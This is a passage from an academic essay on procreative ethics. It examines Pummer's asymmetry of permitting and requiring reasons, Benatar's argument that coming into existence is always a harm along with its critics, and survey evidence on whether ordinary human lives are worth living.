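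In the first case, the requiring reasons favour creating no one, since Amy's suffering counts against creating her and her happiness is not a requiring reason to create her. But her 60 years of happiness are a strong permitting reason, and Pummer thinks it is strong enough to make pressing the button permissible. Not pressing it is also permissible, because no requiring reason favours pressing it. Zeke has no happiness, so nothing permits creating him. Most people wanted the asymmetry to give these verdicts.

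The case of Albert and Zara is harder. Pummer expects many people to think it wrong to create them even if they would create Amy. One response is to restrict the third claim so that happiness can help justify suffering only within the same life. Pummer rejects an absolute restriction because it would make it wrong to press a button that creates billions of very happy people on a distant planet and one person whose life is just barely miserable. He calls this result Different-Lives Antinatalism and finds it implausibly extreme.

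Pummer's compromise is that happiness gives a stronger permission when it belongs to the person who suffers, but other people's happiness also counts for something. He suspects that billions of very happy lives could even justify creating Zeke as a side effect, though no number of marginally happy lives could. His view leaves the original pair undecided, since someone who accepts it can hold that one Albert is not enough to justify creating Zara but a billion would be.

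The compromise matters in practice because a society that goes on having children can be almost certain that some of them will have miserable lives, even though a single couple can regard misery as a small risk to their child. An absolute restriction would make it very hard to justify the practice by the happiness of all the other children. Yet Albert's happiness is no comfort to Zara. Pummer's main argument for overriding her complaint is that refusing to do so seems extreme when the numbers are large, so a reader who doesn't share that intuition has little reason to give up the restriction.

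For the uncertain life, Pummer, following Thomas, weighs the prospects of happiness and suffering and concludes that pressing the button is permissible. The large chance of happiness gives a strong permitting reason to press, while the small chance of suffering gives a fairly weak requiring reason not to. Pummer also considers the argument that refraining is the safe choice, because pressing has a 99 per cent chance of being permissible but not required and a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. That reasoning would forbid nearly all procreation, since any child might turn out to have a miserable life.

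That verdict covers only one press. If enough people press the button, some of the lives will almost certainly be like Zara's, and those who press it can no longer justify doing so only by each being's prospects. At least part of the justification seems to come from happiness in other lives. Someone who accepts the single press but keeps the absolute restriction would have to say that each person may press the button, but that nobody may create the resulting population all at once knowing how each life would go.

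### Are the permissions justified?

Pummer gives no formula for how much happiness is enough. He tells readers who think 60 happy years don't justify six months of suffering to adjust the example by adding happiness or removing suffering. He also warns that the stricter their standard, the closer they come to antinatalism. This is a fair reply about Amy, but it leaves open how to judge a life with 60 happy years and 20 bad ones.

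McMahan's cancelling function is one way a standard might work. If happiness cancels suffering at its full value, it is permissible to create any life worth living. If it cancels at half value, a life needs twice as much happiness as would make it worth living, and it is wrong to create a life that is worth living but has less happiness than that. McMahan supports some discount by noting that most people think it wrong to hurt someone without consent as a means of giving him an equal benefit. But he also notes that it may be permissible to give the benefit when the harm is a foreseen side effect. Parents foresee but don't intend their children's illnesses, so the side-effect case seems the better comparison, and it supports a smaller discount or none.

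McMahan and Earl's charge that the permissions are ad hoc also has some force against Pummer. He answers that complaints generate requiring reasons, while gratitude generates permitting ones. This explains why happiness has different roles for existing and possible people. If we could easily make an existing person happier and don't, she has a complaint, whereas someone we never create does not. Pummer also uses permitting reasons elsewhere, for example to explain why nobody has to lose both legs to save a stranger from a falling boulder.

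The boulder case supports Pummer's view less than it may seem to. In that case, the agent may refuse to help because helping would require a sacrifice from her, whereas in Amy's case the agent may cause suffering because someone else benefits. A person could accept the first kind of permission and doubt the second. Pummer also says only that gratitude "presumptively" gives a permitting reason, because he doesn't want Amy's happiness to permit choosing her over Bobby, who would be just as happy. She would presumably be equally grateful in either situation, so gratitude alone does not explain why her happiness gives permission in only one of them.

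Amy's happiness can excuse causing her to suffer even though it is too weak a reason to require creating her, because a reason can permit an act without requiring it, as the burns do in the burning building case. Her happiness is also a more natural answer to her suffering than a benefit to the agent or a stranger would be, because it belongs to the person who has the complaint.

Pummer also considers a button that would both create Amy and prevent an existing man, Fred, from breaking his toe. He thinks we are required to press it. His three claims don't give this result, because six months of Amy's suffering presumably count for more than Fred's toe. Her happiness would permit us to press the button, but we would also be permitted not to. Pummer therefore adds a Silencing Principle: to the extent that Amy's happiness permits creating her rather than taking an alternative, it also weakens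 the requiring reason to take that alternative. Her suffering then no longer outweighs the reason to spare Fred, so we are required to press the button. Although Amy's happiness cannot itself require us to create her, it can weaken the reason against doing so enough for another reason to require it.

This resembles McMahan's cancelling function, but it can answer Belshaw's objection about avoidable pain because whether happiness silences suffering depends on the alternative. Amy's happiness can silence her suffering when the only other choice is to create no one. If we could give her the same happiness with less pain, her happiness would not favour the more painful life, so the reason to avoid the extra suffering would keep its full strength. Pummer is not committed to the exact principle, and he leaves open how much happiness it takes to silence a given amount of suffering. Until that is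 specified, we cannot use his view to determine how bad Fred's toothache must be before we are required to create someone whose life is much harder than Amy's.

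## Benatar's argument that any pain makes coming into existence a harm

The argument for antinatalism in the last section relied on the claim that Amy's suffering is a reason against creating her, while her happiness is not a reason in favour. The South African philosopher David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion from claims about what is good and bad for her. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a harm, even to someone as lucky as Amy. This argument requires only that a life contain some pain, so it doesn't depend on his separate argument that human lives are much worse than people believe.

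### The four claims

The argument rests on four claims, which Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), restates roughly as follows:

1. It is bad when there is pain.
2. It is good when there is pleasure.
3. It is good when pain is absent, even if nobody is there to enjoy its absence.
4. It is not bad when pleasure is absent, unless somebody is deprived of it.

Pain and pleasure are only examples, since Benatar means the claims to cover harms and benefits of every kind. Applied to Amy, they give this table:

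| | Amy exists | Amy never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | (1) Present: bad | (3) Absent: good |
| Pleasure | (2) Present: good | (4) Absent: not bad |

Benatar compares the two cells in each row. In the first row, the absence of Amy's six months of suffering is better than its presence, so never existing has an advantage. In the second row, her 60 years of happiness are good for her, but Benatar thinks they are no advantage over their absence, because if she never exists, nobody is deprived of them. Since only never existing has an advantage, he concludes that existing is worse for Amy and that creating her harms her.

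This reasoning does not depend on how much pain or pleasure a life contains. If Amy had six thousand years of happiness and one headache, never existing would still have the only advantage.

Benatar makes an exception for a life with pleasure and no pain, like Albert's or Bobby's. Campbell Brown's *Reply to Benatar* quotes him calling such a life "neither a harm nor a benefit" and saying that we should be indifferent between it and never existing. On this view, pressing the button for the uncertain life carries a 1 per cent chance of harming someone and a 99 per cent chance of neither harming nor benefiting anyone.

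### The four judgments

Benatar suspects that most people accept the asymmetry between claims 3 and 4 until they see where it leads. He therefore argues that we should keep it because it is the best explanation of four common judgments:

1. We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy.
2. It is strange to give the benefit to a child as a reason for having her, but it is not strange to give a child's future suffering as a reason for not having her.
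3. We can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that we created her. We cannot regret, for a happy child's sake, that we failed to create her.
4. We are rightly sad about people who suffer in distant places, but we have no need to be sad about the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

The first of the four cases is a version of the procreative asymmetry. Benatar explains it by saying that a miserable child's suffering would be bad and its absence is good, while the absence of a happy child's pleasure is not bad. The same contrast is supposed to explain why nobody needs to cite, regret or mourn the missing pleasure in the other three cases.

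Yoshizawa (2022), in *Reconstructing David Benatar's Asymmetry Argument*, points out that Benatar's only positive support for the asymmetry is that it explains certain other judgments. The rest of his discussion shows that the asymmetry is consistent. The argument is therefore weakened if those judgments are doubtful or if something else explains them equally well.

The philosopher David Spurrett doubts the first judgment, because many religious people and nationalists believe they have a duty to reproduce. Benatar replies that these people have children for the sake of God or the nation, whereas he is discussing duties owed to the possible child. This reply addresses Spurrett's examples but not Spears's surveys, in which about three quarters of participants counted a child's good life in favour of having the child. Even allowing for Aaron's doubts about what the participants meant, the second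 judgment seems less common than Benatar supposes.

Benatar gives little weight to what people say before they have studied the question. He notes that people also speak to the dead at funerals, which doesn't show that the dead can hear. He relies instead on the claim that almost all philosophers who have written about future people accept the first judgment. But philosophers such as Broome and Chappell reject the asymmetry after long reflection, so expert agreement is weaker support than he suggests.

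### Other explanations of the judgments

Several critics accept the judgments and explain them without concluding that every life is a harm. Thaddeus Metz proposes that starting a life is permissible if and only if that life would be worth continuing. Benatar objects that this restates the first judgment without explaining it.

Rivka Weinberg appeals to the idea that interests depend on existence. If we create a miserable child, we damage an actual person's interests, but if we don't create a happy child, there is no person whose interests we have damaged. Benatar replies that Weinberg considers only violations of each supposed duty. Someone who fulfils a duty to create a happy child benefits an actual person, while someone who fulfils the duty not to create a miserable child benefits no actual person. Weinberg has to explain why only the violations matter. Sprigge raised much the same problem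 for Narveson.

David Boonin combines two principles. The first is that a possible person's interests determine whether it would be better for her to exist with her pains and pleasures or not to exist at all. The second is that it is wrong, other things being equal, to choose an option that makes things worse for an actual person. Boonin applies these principles to a "Lucky Child" whose life would contain a million units of pleasure and 100 units of pain. By these principles, creating him is permissible because it is not worse for him, and not creating him is also permissible because no actual person is worse off.

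Benatar has three replies to Boonin:

- The first principle doesn't say which lives serve a possible person's interests. Benatar can accept it and insist that the Lucky Child's interests are better served by not existing.
- The second principle is about wrongness, so it cannot explain judgments about regret and sadness. The first principle actually seems to give us a reason to regret that the Lucky Child doesn't exist.
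- Boonin gives no reason to prefer his second principle to one on which it is wrong to pass up an option that would make things *better* for an actual person.

The second reply is the most damaging, because Benatar has asked his critics to explain all four judgments. The first is less damaging, because Boonin is trying to show that the judgments are compatible with creating good lives, which doesn't require proving which lives are good.

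In *Critical Study*, a review of Benatar's book, Harman (2009) holds instead that we have strong reasons to avoid causing suffering and much weaker reasons to cause good experiences. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, objects that this does not explain why we have a much stronger reason to add decades of happiness to an existing person's life than to create someone who will enjoy as many happy decades.

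Frick's requirement that anyone we create have a life worth living seems to do better. Creating Zeke violates this requirement, which gives us something to regret, but not creating Amy meets it and leaves us nothing to regret. Frick can explain the fourth judgment by appealing to moral status, which distant sufferers have and people who never exist lack. His account may cover all four judgments with one idea, and it doesn't imply that creating Amy harms her. Someone who rejects Frick's argument for the requirement will need a different explanation, but Benatar can't claim that his asymmetry is the only unified explanation.

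### Putting numbers in the table

A natural objection to Benatar is that the table ignores the amounts of pleasure and pain. Suppose Amy's happiness counts as 60 and suffering has three times the weight of happiness, so her six months of suffering count as −1.5. Her existence then totals 58.5. If she never exists, the absence of her pleasure counts as 0, since it is neither good nor bad. Even if the absence of her pain counts as +1.5, never existing totals only 1.5, far less than existing.

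More generally, let *q* be the value of the pleasure in a life and *p* the size of the pain. Existing totals *q* − *p* and never existing totals *p*, so existing is better whenever *q* is more than 2*p*. If the absence of pain also counts as 0, existing is better whenever *q* is more than *p*, which is the ordinary test of whether a life is worth living. Either way, the Lucky Child's existence is far better than his nonexistence.

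Benatar rejects this arithmetic because giving cell 2 a positive number and cell 4 a zero makes the pleasure an advantage over its absence, which he denies. He illustrates the supposed mistake with two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy never falls ill but lacks the capacity for quick recovery. The capacity is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it. If we gave Sick −1 for illness and +3 for quick recovery, and gave Healthy +1 for avoiding illness and 0 for lacking the capacity, Sick would score 2 and Healthy 1. This is absurd, since Healthy is clearly better off.

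A simpler explanation for the absurd result is that it comes from scoring quick recovery as a good in its own right, when it is valuable only because it shortens illness. Suppose Sick would be ill for 30 days a year without his capacity and is ill for 10 days with it. The capacity saves him 20 days of illness, but he is still ill for 10 days more than Healthy. If we count only what is good or bad in itself, Healthy correctly comes out ahead. Pleasure, unlike quick recovery, is good in itself, so the example gives us no reason to leave it out of the sum.

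Brill attacks the analogy on similar grounds. Benatar replies that he needs an example of a good whose absence deprives nobody. An existing person who lacks something good in itself is usually deprived of it, so Benatar has to use a good that is valuable only for its effects. This explains why he chose the example, but it doesn't show that the verdict carries over to pleasure. Quick recovery would be useless to Healthy, so he isn't deprived by lacking it, but happiness would not be useless to Amy.

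Benatar also says he doesn't need the analogy of Sick and Healthy to prove anything, because he has already established the asymmetry by showing that it explains the four judgments. If so, the analogy can't help persuade someone who doubts claim 4, and that person has no reason to reject the arithmetic.

### Can absent pain be good for someone who never exists?

Claim 3 seems to require a good that belongs to no one. Harman objects that claims 1 and 2 are about what is bad and good for a person, whereas claims 3 and 4 could only be about what is good or bad impersonally. If so, we can't use them to show that existing is worse *for Amy*.

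In *Still Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar (2012) answers Harman and several other critics. According to Yoshizawa's *A Dilemma for Benatar's Asymmetry Argument* (2021), he argues that we can judge two outcomes by the interests of a person who exists in only one of them. On this view, if Amy exists in only one outcome, we can still say that an outcome without her pain is better, judged by her interests, than one with it.

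This answer creates a problem for claim 4. If we judge both outcomes by Amy's interests, an outcome without her 60 happy years seems worse than one with them. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2014) defend this conclusion in *On the social and personal value of existence*, arguing that existing with a good life can be better for a person than never existing, and that never existing can be worse for him. McMahan avoids the problem by holding that existence can be good for Amy without being better or worse for her than the alternative. Neither view leaves room for Benatar's asymmetry, because both rows of the table contain a comparison that matters to Amy on the first view and neither row does on the second.

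Benatar's defense is that missing pleasure is bad only for someone who is deprived of it. He imagines beings called "shmersons", who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. He thinks it would be bizarre to consider the world worse because no shmersons exist to enjoy this. He concludes that pleasure is good for those who exist, but that the existence of beings who have it isn't good in itself.

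The example makes it hard to mourn missing shmersons. But someone could equally say that never existing is no *better* for a shmerson who would have had an earache, since there is no shmerson to be spared it. To preserve claim 3, Benatar has to consider the interests a shmerson would have had. He still needs a reason to consider her interest in avoiding pain and ignore her interest in pleasure, and his only reason is that doing so explains the four judgments.

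### The logic of "better than"

Benatar explains that "good" and "not bad" in the right-hand column of his table are comparisons. The absence of pain is better than its presence, and the absence of pleasure is no worse than its presence. Considered in themselves, both absences are neutral. His evaluations are therefore as follows:

| | Considered in itself | Compared with the other cell in its row |
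|---|---|---|
| Amy's pain | Bad | Worse |
| The absence of her pain | Neutral | Better |
| Amy's pleasure | Good | Not better |
| The absence of her pleasure | Neutral | Not worse |

The evaluations in the middle column are symmetrical, so the asymmetry appears only in the comparisons. This makes "not bad" easy to misread. Many people would agree that the absence of Amy's pleasure is not bad in the sense of being neutral. It doesn't follow that this absence is no worse than 60 years of happiness, which Benatar's argument requires.

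Bradley (2010), in *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, argues that Benatar's claims are inconsistent. As Draper reports the argument, it considers two common definitions of "good":

- If "good" means "better than its absence", then pleasure is better than its absence, so the absence of pleasure is worse. This contradicts claim 4.
- If "good" means "better than something neutral", then pleasure is better than anything neutral. The absence of Amy's pleasure is neutral, so her pleasure is better than its absence. This also contradicts claim 4.

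Benatar replies to the first part that pleasure is better than its absence when someone is deprived of it, and that he has never denied this. The second part is harder to answer, because he agrees that the absence of pleasure is neutral in itself. Draper tries to help him by denying that we can place pleasure and its absence on a single scale when the absence is due to someone never existing. This removes the contradiction but undermines Benatar's conclusion.

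Brown objects that Benatar's view leads to dubious rankings. The trouble is easy to see if we compare three outcomes:

- *Pinprick:* someone has 60 years of happiness and one pinprick.
- *Dull:* the same person has a painless life whose only good is a moment of mild pleasure.
- *Nothing:* the person never exists.

On Benatar's view, Nothing is better than Pinprick, and we should be indifferent between Dull and Nothing. If indifference means the two are equally good, Dull must also be better than Pinprick. But Pinprick is obviously the better life. Benatar can agree, because an existing person who had only the moment of mild pleasure would be deprived of 60 happy years. His rankings are then circular, because Pinprick is better than Dull, Dull is as good as Nothing, and Nothing is better than Pinprick.

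Benatar could avoid the circular ranking by saying that comparisons with never existing don't combine with comparisons between lives. But then it is unclear what he means by saying that existing is "worse" for Amy, since he would no longer be using "worse" in the usual way. Lohmar, in *The Problem with Evaluating the Comparative Prudential Value of Procreation Asymmetrically*, also argues that accounts like Benatar's lead to circular rankings. He adds that they conflict with the plausible assumption that how two things compare depends on how good each is in itself.

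### Yoshizawa's dilemma: parts of lives and whole lives

Yoshizawa's objection in the 2021 paper is compatible with the four claims. He points out that the four judgments are about whole lives, happy or miserable, while Benatar applies the asymmetry to parts of lives, such as individual pains and pleasures. Benatar has to move from judging the parts to judging the whole life at some point, and the result depends on when he does it.

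If Benatar compares the parts first, every pain is a disadvantage of existing and no pleasure is an advantage, so a happy life and a miserable life are both harms. In Yoshizawa's view, the asymmetry then fails to explain the judgments. People who accept the first judgment think that creating a happy child is optional, not that we have a duty to avoid it. People who accept the third don't think that we should feel relieved whenever we fail to create a happy child.

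Alternatively, Benatar could add up the goods and bads in each life before applying the asymmetry. The table would then have one row for a miserable life, whose presence is bad and whose absence is good, and one for a happy life, whose presence is good and whose absence is not bad. This version explains all four judgments, but it no longer implies that creating Amy harms her, because her life as a whole is happy.

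The first half of the dilemma is weaker than Yoshizawa suggests. Benatar's conclusion is consistent with the judgments as he words them, since a duty not to create happy people implies that we have no duty to create them. Most people deny that we have a duty not to create happy people, but, as Yoshizawa accepts, counting antinatalism itself against the argument would beg the question.

The second half weakens Benatar's argument more. If the asymmetry explains the judgments just as well when we apply it to whole lives, the judgments give us no reason to apply it to single pains. Yoshizawa considers a possible reply, suggested by Benatar, that because ordinary people think imprecisely about procreation, a good explanation of their judgments might not match them exactly. Yoshizawa answers that this would help only if there were no other good explanation, and the whole-life version is at least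 as good.

Benatar might also repeat his objection to Tim Bayne, who had proposed that avoiding a miserable life is good but missing out on a good one is not bad. Benatar objected that this merely restated the first judgment. But Bayne's proposal is about value and the first judgment is about duty, so the proposal can explain the judgment. Yoshizawa's version also uses the structure of Benatar's own asymmetry, so Benatar can't easily call it a mere restatement. Yoshizawa has since published another paper on the subject, *The Wrong Inference to the Best Explanation for Anti-Natalism* (2025).

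### Draper: accepting the asymmetry and rejecting the conclusion

Draper accepts all four claims, even as applied to individual pains and pleasures, but denies that they make existing worse for Amy. She traces them to what she calls the Fundamental Asymmetry: a person's pain is bad whether or not they ever exist, but their pleasure has value only if they exist at some time.

On this account, the standards for comparing two outcomes depend on which outcome is actual. If Amy exists, both her pleasure and her pain count, and existing is better. If she never exists, her pain still counts against creating her but her pleasure has no value, so never existing is better. We have to decide what to do when the two sets of standards conflict.

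One option is to use only the standards that apply in both outcomes. Amy's pain counts under both sets of standards, while her pleasure counts under only one, so this method gives Benatar's result. Draper prefers to rank the outcomes by each set of standards separately. If both sets give the same ranking, we accept it. If they disagree, the outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

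This method gives attractive results for the test cases. Never existing is better for Zeke by both sets of standards, so creating him is worse for him. The two sets give different results for Amy, so creating her is neither better nor worse for her. Draper can therefore agree with Benatar that never existing is better than Amy's life in one respect, and that her life is better in no respect, without concluding that never existing is better overall.

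Draper defends her method by appealing to the common-sense judgment that someone with a very good life would not have been better off never existing. Benatar can object that his argument is meant to overturn this judgment. But he also needs a method of ranking the outcomes, and the four claims don't supply one. His conclusion doesn't follow unless he can show independently that we should ignore standards that apply in only one outcome.

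Incomparability has its own drawback. If *k* is 1, Draper's method leads to the same conclusion about a life with 60 years of happiness and 59 years of suffering as it does about Amy's. The extra suffering makes no difference until it outweighs the happiness. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out bad things that we might expect to make an outcome worse. He rejects it, and anyone who shares his suspicion will be uneasy with Draper's position. However, in *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen (2021) argues that Benatar's case for antinatalism depends on misunderstanding the kind of neutrality that good lives have.

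### Does the argument imply that death is good?

Benatar denies that Amy should want to stop existing just because existing is worse for her than never existing. Once she exists, death would deprive her of future pleasures, and it would also annihilate her, which he thinks may be bad in itself. On his view, a life can therefore be worth continuing even though it was not worth starting.

Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, accepts for the sake of argument that death can be bad both because it deprives people of happiness and because it annihilates them. He argues that Benatar is still committed to thinking that death is good for most people, if not everyone. If human lives are as bad as Benatar claims in his other argument, death usually prevents more suffering than happiness. Leak considers whether optimism could change this. If the rest of someone's life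 would be worth −20 and her optimism adds 30, it becomes worth 10 and death would be bad for her. But Leak thinks that few lives, if any, are close enough to being worth continuing for optimism to make this difference. As for annihilation, he argues that we might regret the destruction of a great painting that had decayed beyond repair and still think it better to destroy it.

This objection depends on Benatar's pessimism about the quality of life, so it doesn't apply to Amy, who has far more happiness than suffering ahead of her for most of her life. An antinatalist who relied only on the asymmetry could therefore say that we should not create Amy but she has every reason to go on living. But Leak points out that the asymmetry alone makes a weak case against creating people, because it doesn't show how bad coming into existence is.

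### A life with a single pinprick

If Amy's only suffering were one pinprick, creating her would still harm her, according to Benatar's comparison. Brill finds it remarkable that the argument seems to imply this, but Benatar accepts that existing is a harm however much pain and pleasure it contains.

Benatar doesn't conclude that creating her must be wrong. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, he says that the asymmetry alone doesn't establish antinatalism, because it leaves open how great the harm is. Yoshizawa reports that Benatar thinks other considerations, including other people's interests, may outweigh a minor harm. A couple who badly wanted a child could presumably be justified in creating one whose only pain would be a pinprick. In the test case, nobody else has anything to gain, so nothing would offset the harm.

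This makes Amy's own happiness strangely unimportant, because her parents' pleasure in having her could justify the pinprick but her 60 years of happiness could not. Anyone who thinks the main reason to create Amy is the life she will enjoy has grounds to doubt claim 4.

Benatar also has difficulty saying how large the harm is. Yoshizawa reports him as saying that his table isn't a guide to how bad it is to come into existence. If only pain determines the size of the harm, then creating the original Amy harms her exactly as much as creating Zara harms Zara, since each suffers for six months, even though Amy also has 60 happy years and Zara has none. If Amy's happiness makes the harm smaller, then it improves how her existence compares with never existing, which Benatar set out to deny.

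Even if the asymmetry is true, it doesn't support an absolute rule against creating beings that suffer. If someone had a good enough reason, Benatar would allow them to create a being that would feel very little pain, as long as that reason wasn't the being's own happiness.

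## When a life with pain is good enough to start

Benatar's asymmetry leaves open how much harm we do by creating someone. He addresses that question with a second argument, about the quality of human lives, which he also treats as an independent reason to think that coming into existence is a harm. This argument matters even to people who reject the asymmetry. They can say that Amy's life is worth living because her happiness outweighs her suffering, but if people badly underestimate the suffering in ordinary lives, few real children will be as fortunate as Amy.

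### Starting a life and continuing one

Benatar thinks "a life worth living" can mean either a life worth starting or a life worth continuing, and that the standard for starting is higher. His example is a missing limb. Most people think life without a limb is well worth continuing, but he claims that most of them also think it better not to create someone who will lack one.

DeGrazia (2010), in *Is it wrong to impose the harms of human life?*, asks why the standard should depend on whether the person already exists. One answer he finds promising is that an existing person has some say in how good her life is, and since most people value their lives, this tends to make existing lives better. But Benatar can't easily use this answer, because he gives little weight to people's own opinions of their lives.

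DeGrazia also offers another explanation of the limb example, which distinguishes whether a life is good for the person who lives it from whether it would be right to start it. A couple might decide against having a child without a limb because they couldn't give her the care she would need, even though they accept that her life would be worth living.

Bayne (2010), in *In Defence of Genethical Parity*, suspects that people confuse the thought that a child is unfortunate to have been born without a limb with the thought that she is unfortunate to have been born at all. He suggests considering her point of view. Most of us would think it unreasonable for her to regret her own birth, and it would be odd to insist on her behalf that her life was not worth starting.

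Bayne considers a harder case from the philosopher Saul Smilansky. A concentration camp survivor feels near the end of his life that it was worthwhile, but also thinks it might have been preferable never to have been born, because he would have been spared the suffering. Bayne replies that the survivor may mean that he made the best of his life, or that the later part of it was good. He would not be endorsing his whole life in either case, so he could consistently wish he had never been born.

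A higher standard for starting a life is also hard to set. Bayne cites Laura Purdy, who wants to prevent the birth of people at significant risk of worse-than-normal lives, and John Harris, who argues for an obligation to avoid creating people who will have disease or injury. Nearly everyone has some disease or injury, so Harris's standard could rule out almost all lives. Purdy's depends on what is normal, and average welfare has risen so much since 1700 that an ordinary life from that time might not qualify today. Bayne prefers a single standard on which a life is worth starting or continuing if its goods defeat its harms.

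Much of the apparent gap between the two standards comes from applying one standard to different stretches of time. Suppose a life would contain 30 years of suffering followed by 20 years of happiness, and a year of each has equal weight. The total is −10, so the life is not worth starting. At age 30, only the happy years remain, so it is worth continuing. If instead 30 happy years come before 20 years of suffering, the life is worth starting but not worth continuing after 30. Benatar says that if a life is not worth continuing, it is even more clearly not worth beginning. That is plausible for a condition that lasts from birth to death, but false for lives that get worse.

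### Benatar's case that lives are worse than they seem

Most people say they are glad to be alive. Benatar thinks this is weak evidence, for three psychological reasons:

- People have an optimism bias. They recall good experiences more readily than bad ones and expect too much of the future.
- They adapt. After a misfortune their opinion of their lives falls and then climbs back, even if nothing has improved.
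- They compare themselves with others, so they tend to overlook the harms that everyone suffers.

Brooke Alan Trisel objects that psychologists mostly study undergraduates, many of them American. Benatar answers that researchers have found the same bias in children and mill-workers, and in other countries.

He then lists what people overlook. As Pearson explains in the master's thesis *Child-focused Arguments Against Procreation*, hunger, tiredness and the need for a toilet build up over hours, while relief takes minutes. Desires go unsatisfied for a time, and once we satisfy them, new ones replace them. We call a ninety-year life long only because nobody lives for a thousand years.

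DeGrazia thinks small discomforts matter less than Benatar supposes. A man on a diet may feel hungry and still feel fine, because he is pleased to be keeping to it. Desires also differ in importance. Someone who has raised a family, had a decent career and stayed healthy into old age has satisfied desires that matter far more than her daily wish to be slightly warmer.

The complaint that life is too short has a different flaw. Pearson argues that doubling a life's length while keeping its average quality the same doubles its value, whether that value is positive or negative. A good life of eighty years is therefore much less good than one of eight hundred of the same quality, but it is still good. The same reply applies whenever Benatar measures human lives against an ideal. He compares this to marking a student's work out of 100 while setting separate marks for a pass and a first-class pass.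 But we can't tell from a mark of 40 alone whether the student has passed. To show that ordinary lives fail, Benatar has to say where the pass mark is, and his suggestion that only a perfect life avoids being a harm depends on the asymmetry.

Severe suffering makes a stronger case against starting a life, because enough of it could outweigh the good. Benatar cites an estimate that more than 116 million Americans have pain lasting from weeks to years. Trisel had pointed out that in a World Health Organization study, only 22 per cent of primary care patients had persistent pain in the previous year. Benatar replies that the share over a lifetime must be much higher. He is surely right, although people who visit a doctor are more likely than others to be in pain. The figures don't measure how much happiness the same people had.

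Benatar's last argument is that even if many lives are good, any child might suffer terribly, so parents play Russian roulette with the gun pointed at someone else. DeGrazia answers that many people have good lives and that prospective parents can often predict with reasonable confidence whether their child will. But he thinks many decisions to have children, perhaps most, are irresponsible, because the parents lack the maturity, commitment or resources to be confident that their child will have a good life.

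### What people report about their lives

Surveys of life satisfaction ask people to rate their lives as a whole. In the *World Happiness Report*, the scale is a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. Pearson gives these averages from the 2017 edition:

| Region | Average rating |
|---|---|
| World | 5.31 |
| North America, Australia and New Zealand | 7.05 |
| Southeast Asia | 5.37 |
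| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4.29 |

Pearson takes the differences between regions' average ratings as evidence that bias doesn't prevent people from assessing their own lives. If everyone adapted fully and compared themselves only with their neighbours, those averages should have been similar. Benatar had already answered a similar argument from Smilansky by pointing out that people everywhere might overestimate their lives while still rating them lower where conditions are worse.

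Benatar's reply is correct, but it doesn't show that accurate ratings would be low. Pearson's best objection is that Benatar never estimates how large the bias is. A spear-fisher sees fish in the wrong place because water bends light, but still catches them by correcting for the error. Without an estimate of the error in people's ratings, we can't tell whether correcting for it would leave most lives good.

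Even if every answer were accurate, the ladder would still have no rung marking the point at which life stops being worth living. A rating of 4.29 is below the middle of the scale, but the middle is only halfway between the best and worst lives the respondent can imagine. The survey can show that people in one region rate their lives higher than people in another do, but not how many of those lives are worth living.

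Asking people about the present moment avoids part of the problem with memory. Benatar himself accepts that people can't be mistaken about whether they are in pain or feeling pleasure now. The psychologists Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene used this approach in an unpublished survey of 8,500 people, which William MacAskill describes in his book *What We Owe the Future*. According to Fast Company Middle East, the researchers contacted participants at random times and asked what they were doing and how long it would last. They then asked whether participants would skip to the end of the activity if they could, so that it still took place but they didn't experience it. Someone making tea, for example, would blink and find herself drinking it.

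On average, people chose to skip 40 per cent of their waking hours, or almost six and a half hours a day, according to critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022). This supports Benatar's claim that people overlook much of what is tedious or unpleasant in their lives. But people may choose to skip hours that contain no suffering. Waiting for a kettle is dull, for example, and a person may want to skip it only because she is looking forward to the tea.

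Whether the survey suggests that the average life is good depends on how bad the skipped hours are. If each were as bad as each remaining hour was good, the average waking life would have a value of 0.6 − 0.4*k*, where *k* is again the weight of suffering relative to happiness. It would be worth living only if *k* were below 1.5. If half the skipped hours were neutral, the limit would rise to 3. Caviola and colleagues found a range for *k* of about 1.5 to 3, so the survey could suggest that the average life is worth living or that it isn't. The survey can't settle this because it didn't measure how bad the skipped hours were, and counted an hour in a queue the same as an hour of agony.

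A more direct method is to ask people whether they wish they had never been born. Gallup asked American teenagers whether they agreed with three statements: that they would choose their current lives, that they would rather be someone else, and that they wished they had never been born. About 76 per cent said they would choose their current lives (81 per cent of those aged 13 to 15 and 69 per cent of those aged 16 and 17). The other 24 per cent were not necessarily sorry to exist, because a teenager who rejected the first statement might only have wanted a different school or better health. The poll also didn't measure how people judge their lives at 50 or 80.

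Older people may judge their lives as a whole more favourably. In YouGov's *Does life have meaning?*, 59 per cent of Britons said they had lived a meaningful life and 23 per cent said they had not. Among those over 60, 73 per cent said they had. But whether a life is meaningful doesn't depend only on how pleasant it is, so these answers are only indirect evidence about the balance of good and bad.

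Benatar would attribute all such answers to the biases he describes. Smilansky argues that life can't be so bad when very few people kill themselves. Benatar similarly replies that evolution has made people cling to life, and that someone who overestimates how good her life is will want to continue it even when it is no longer worth living.

DeGrazia responds that valuing one's life helps to make it valuable, which limits how wrong a person can be about it. This also affects how we should understand adaptation. If a woman who loses her sight is miserable for a year and then enjoys her days as much as before, her higher rating of her life may be accurate, because she is suffering less. Her blindness makes that rating too high only if it makes her life worse regardless of how she feels. Benatar accepts that optimism can improve a life, but not by enough to make it as good as the optimist believes.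 That seems right about a person who has forgotten her pain, but much less obvious about one who no longer feels it.

### Weighing suffering against happiness

To judge whether someone's life was worth living, we need to know how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering, even if we have a perfect record of everything she felt. On the simplest view, equal amounts have equal weight, so *k*, the amount of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering, is 1. This requires a common scale, and Pearson doubts that there is a correct one for long periods. He knows people who would refuse a year of torture in exchange for a thousand years of happiness, and others who would accept it for less than a year of happiness. None of them has experienced either trade, but their different answers suggest that the right rate may differ from person to person.

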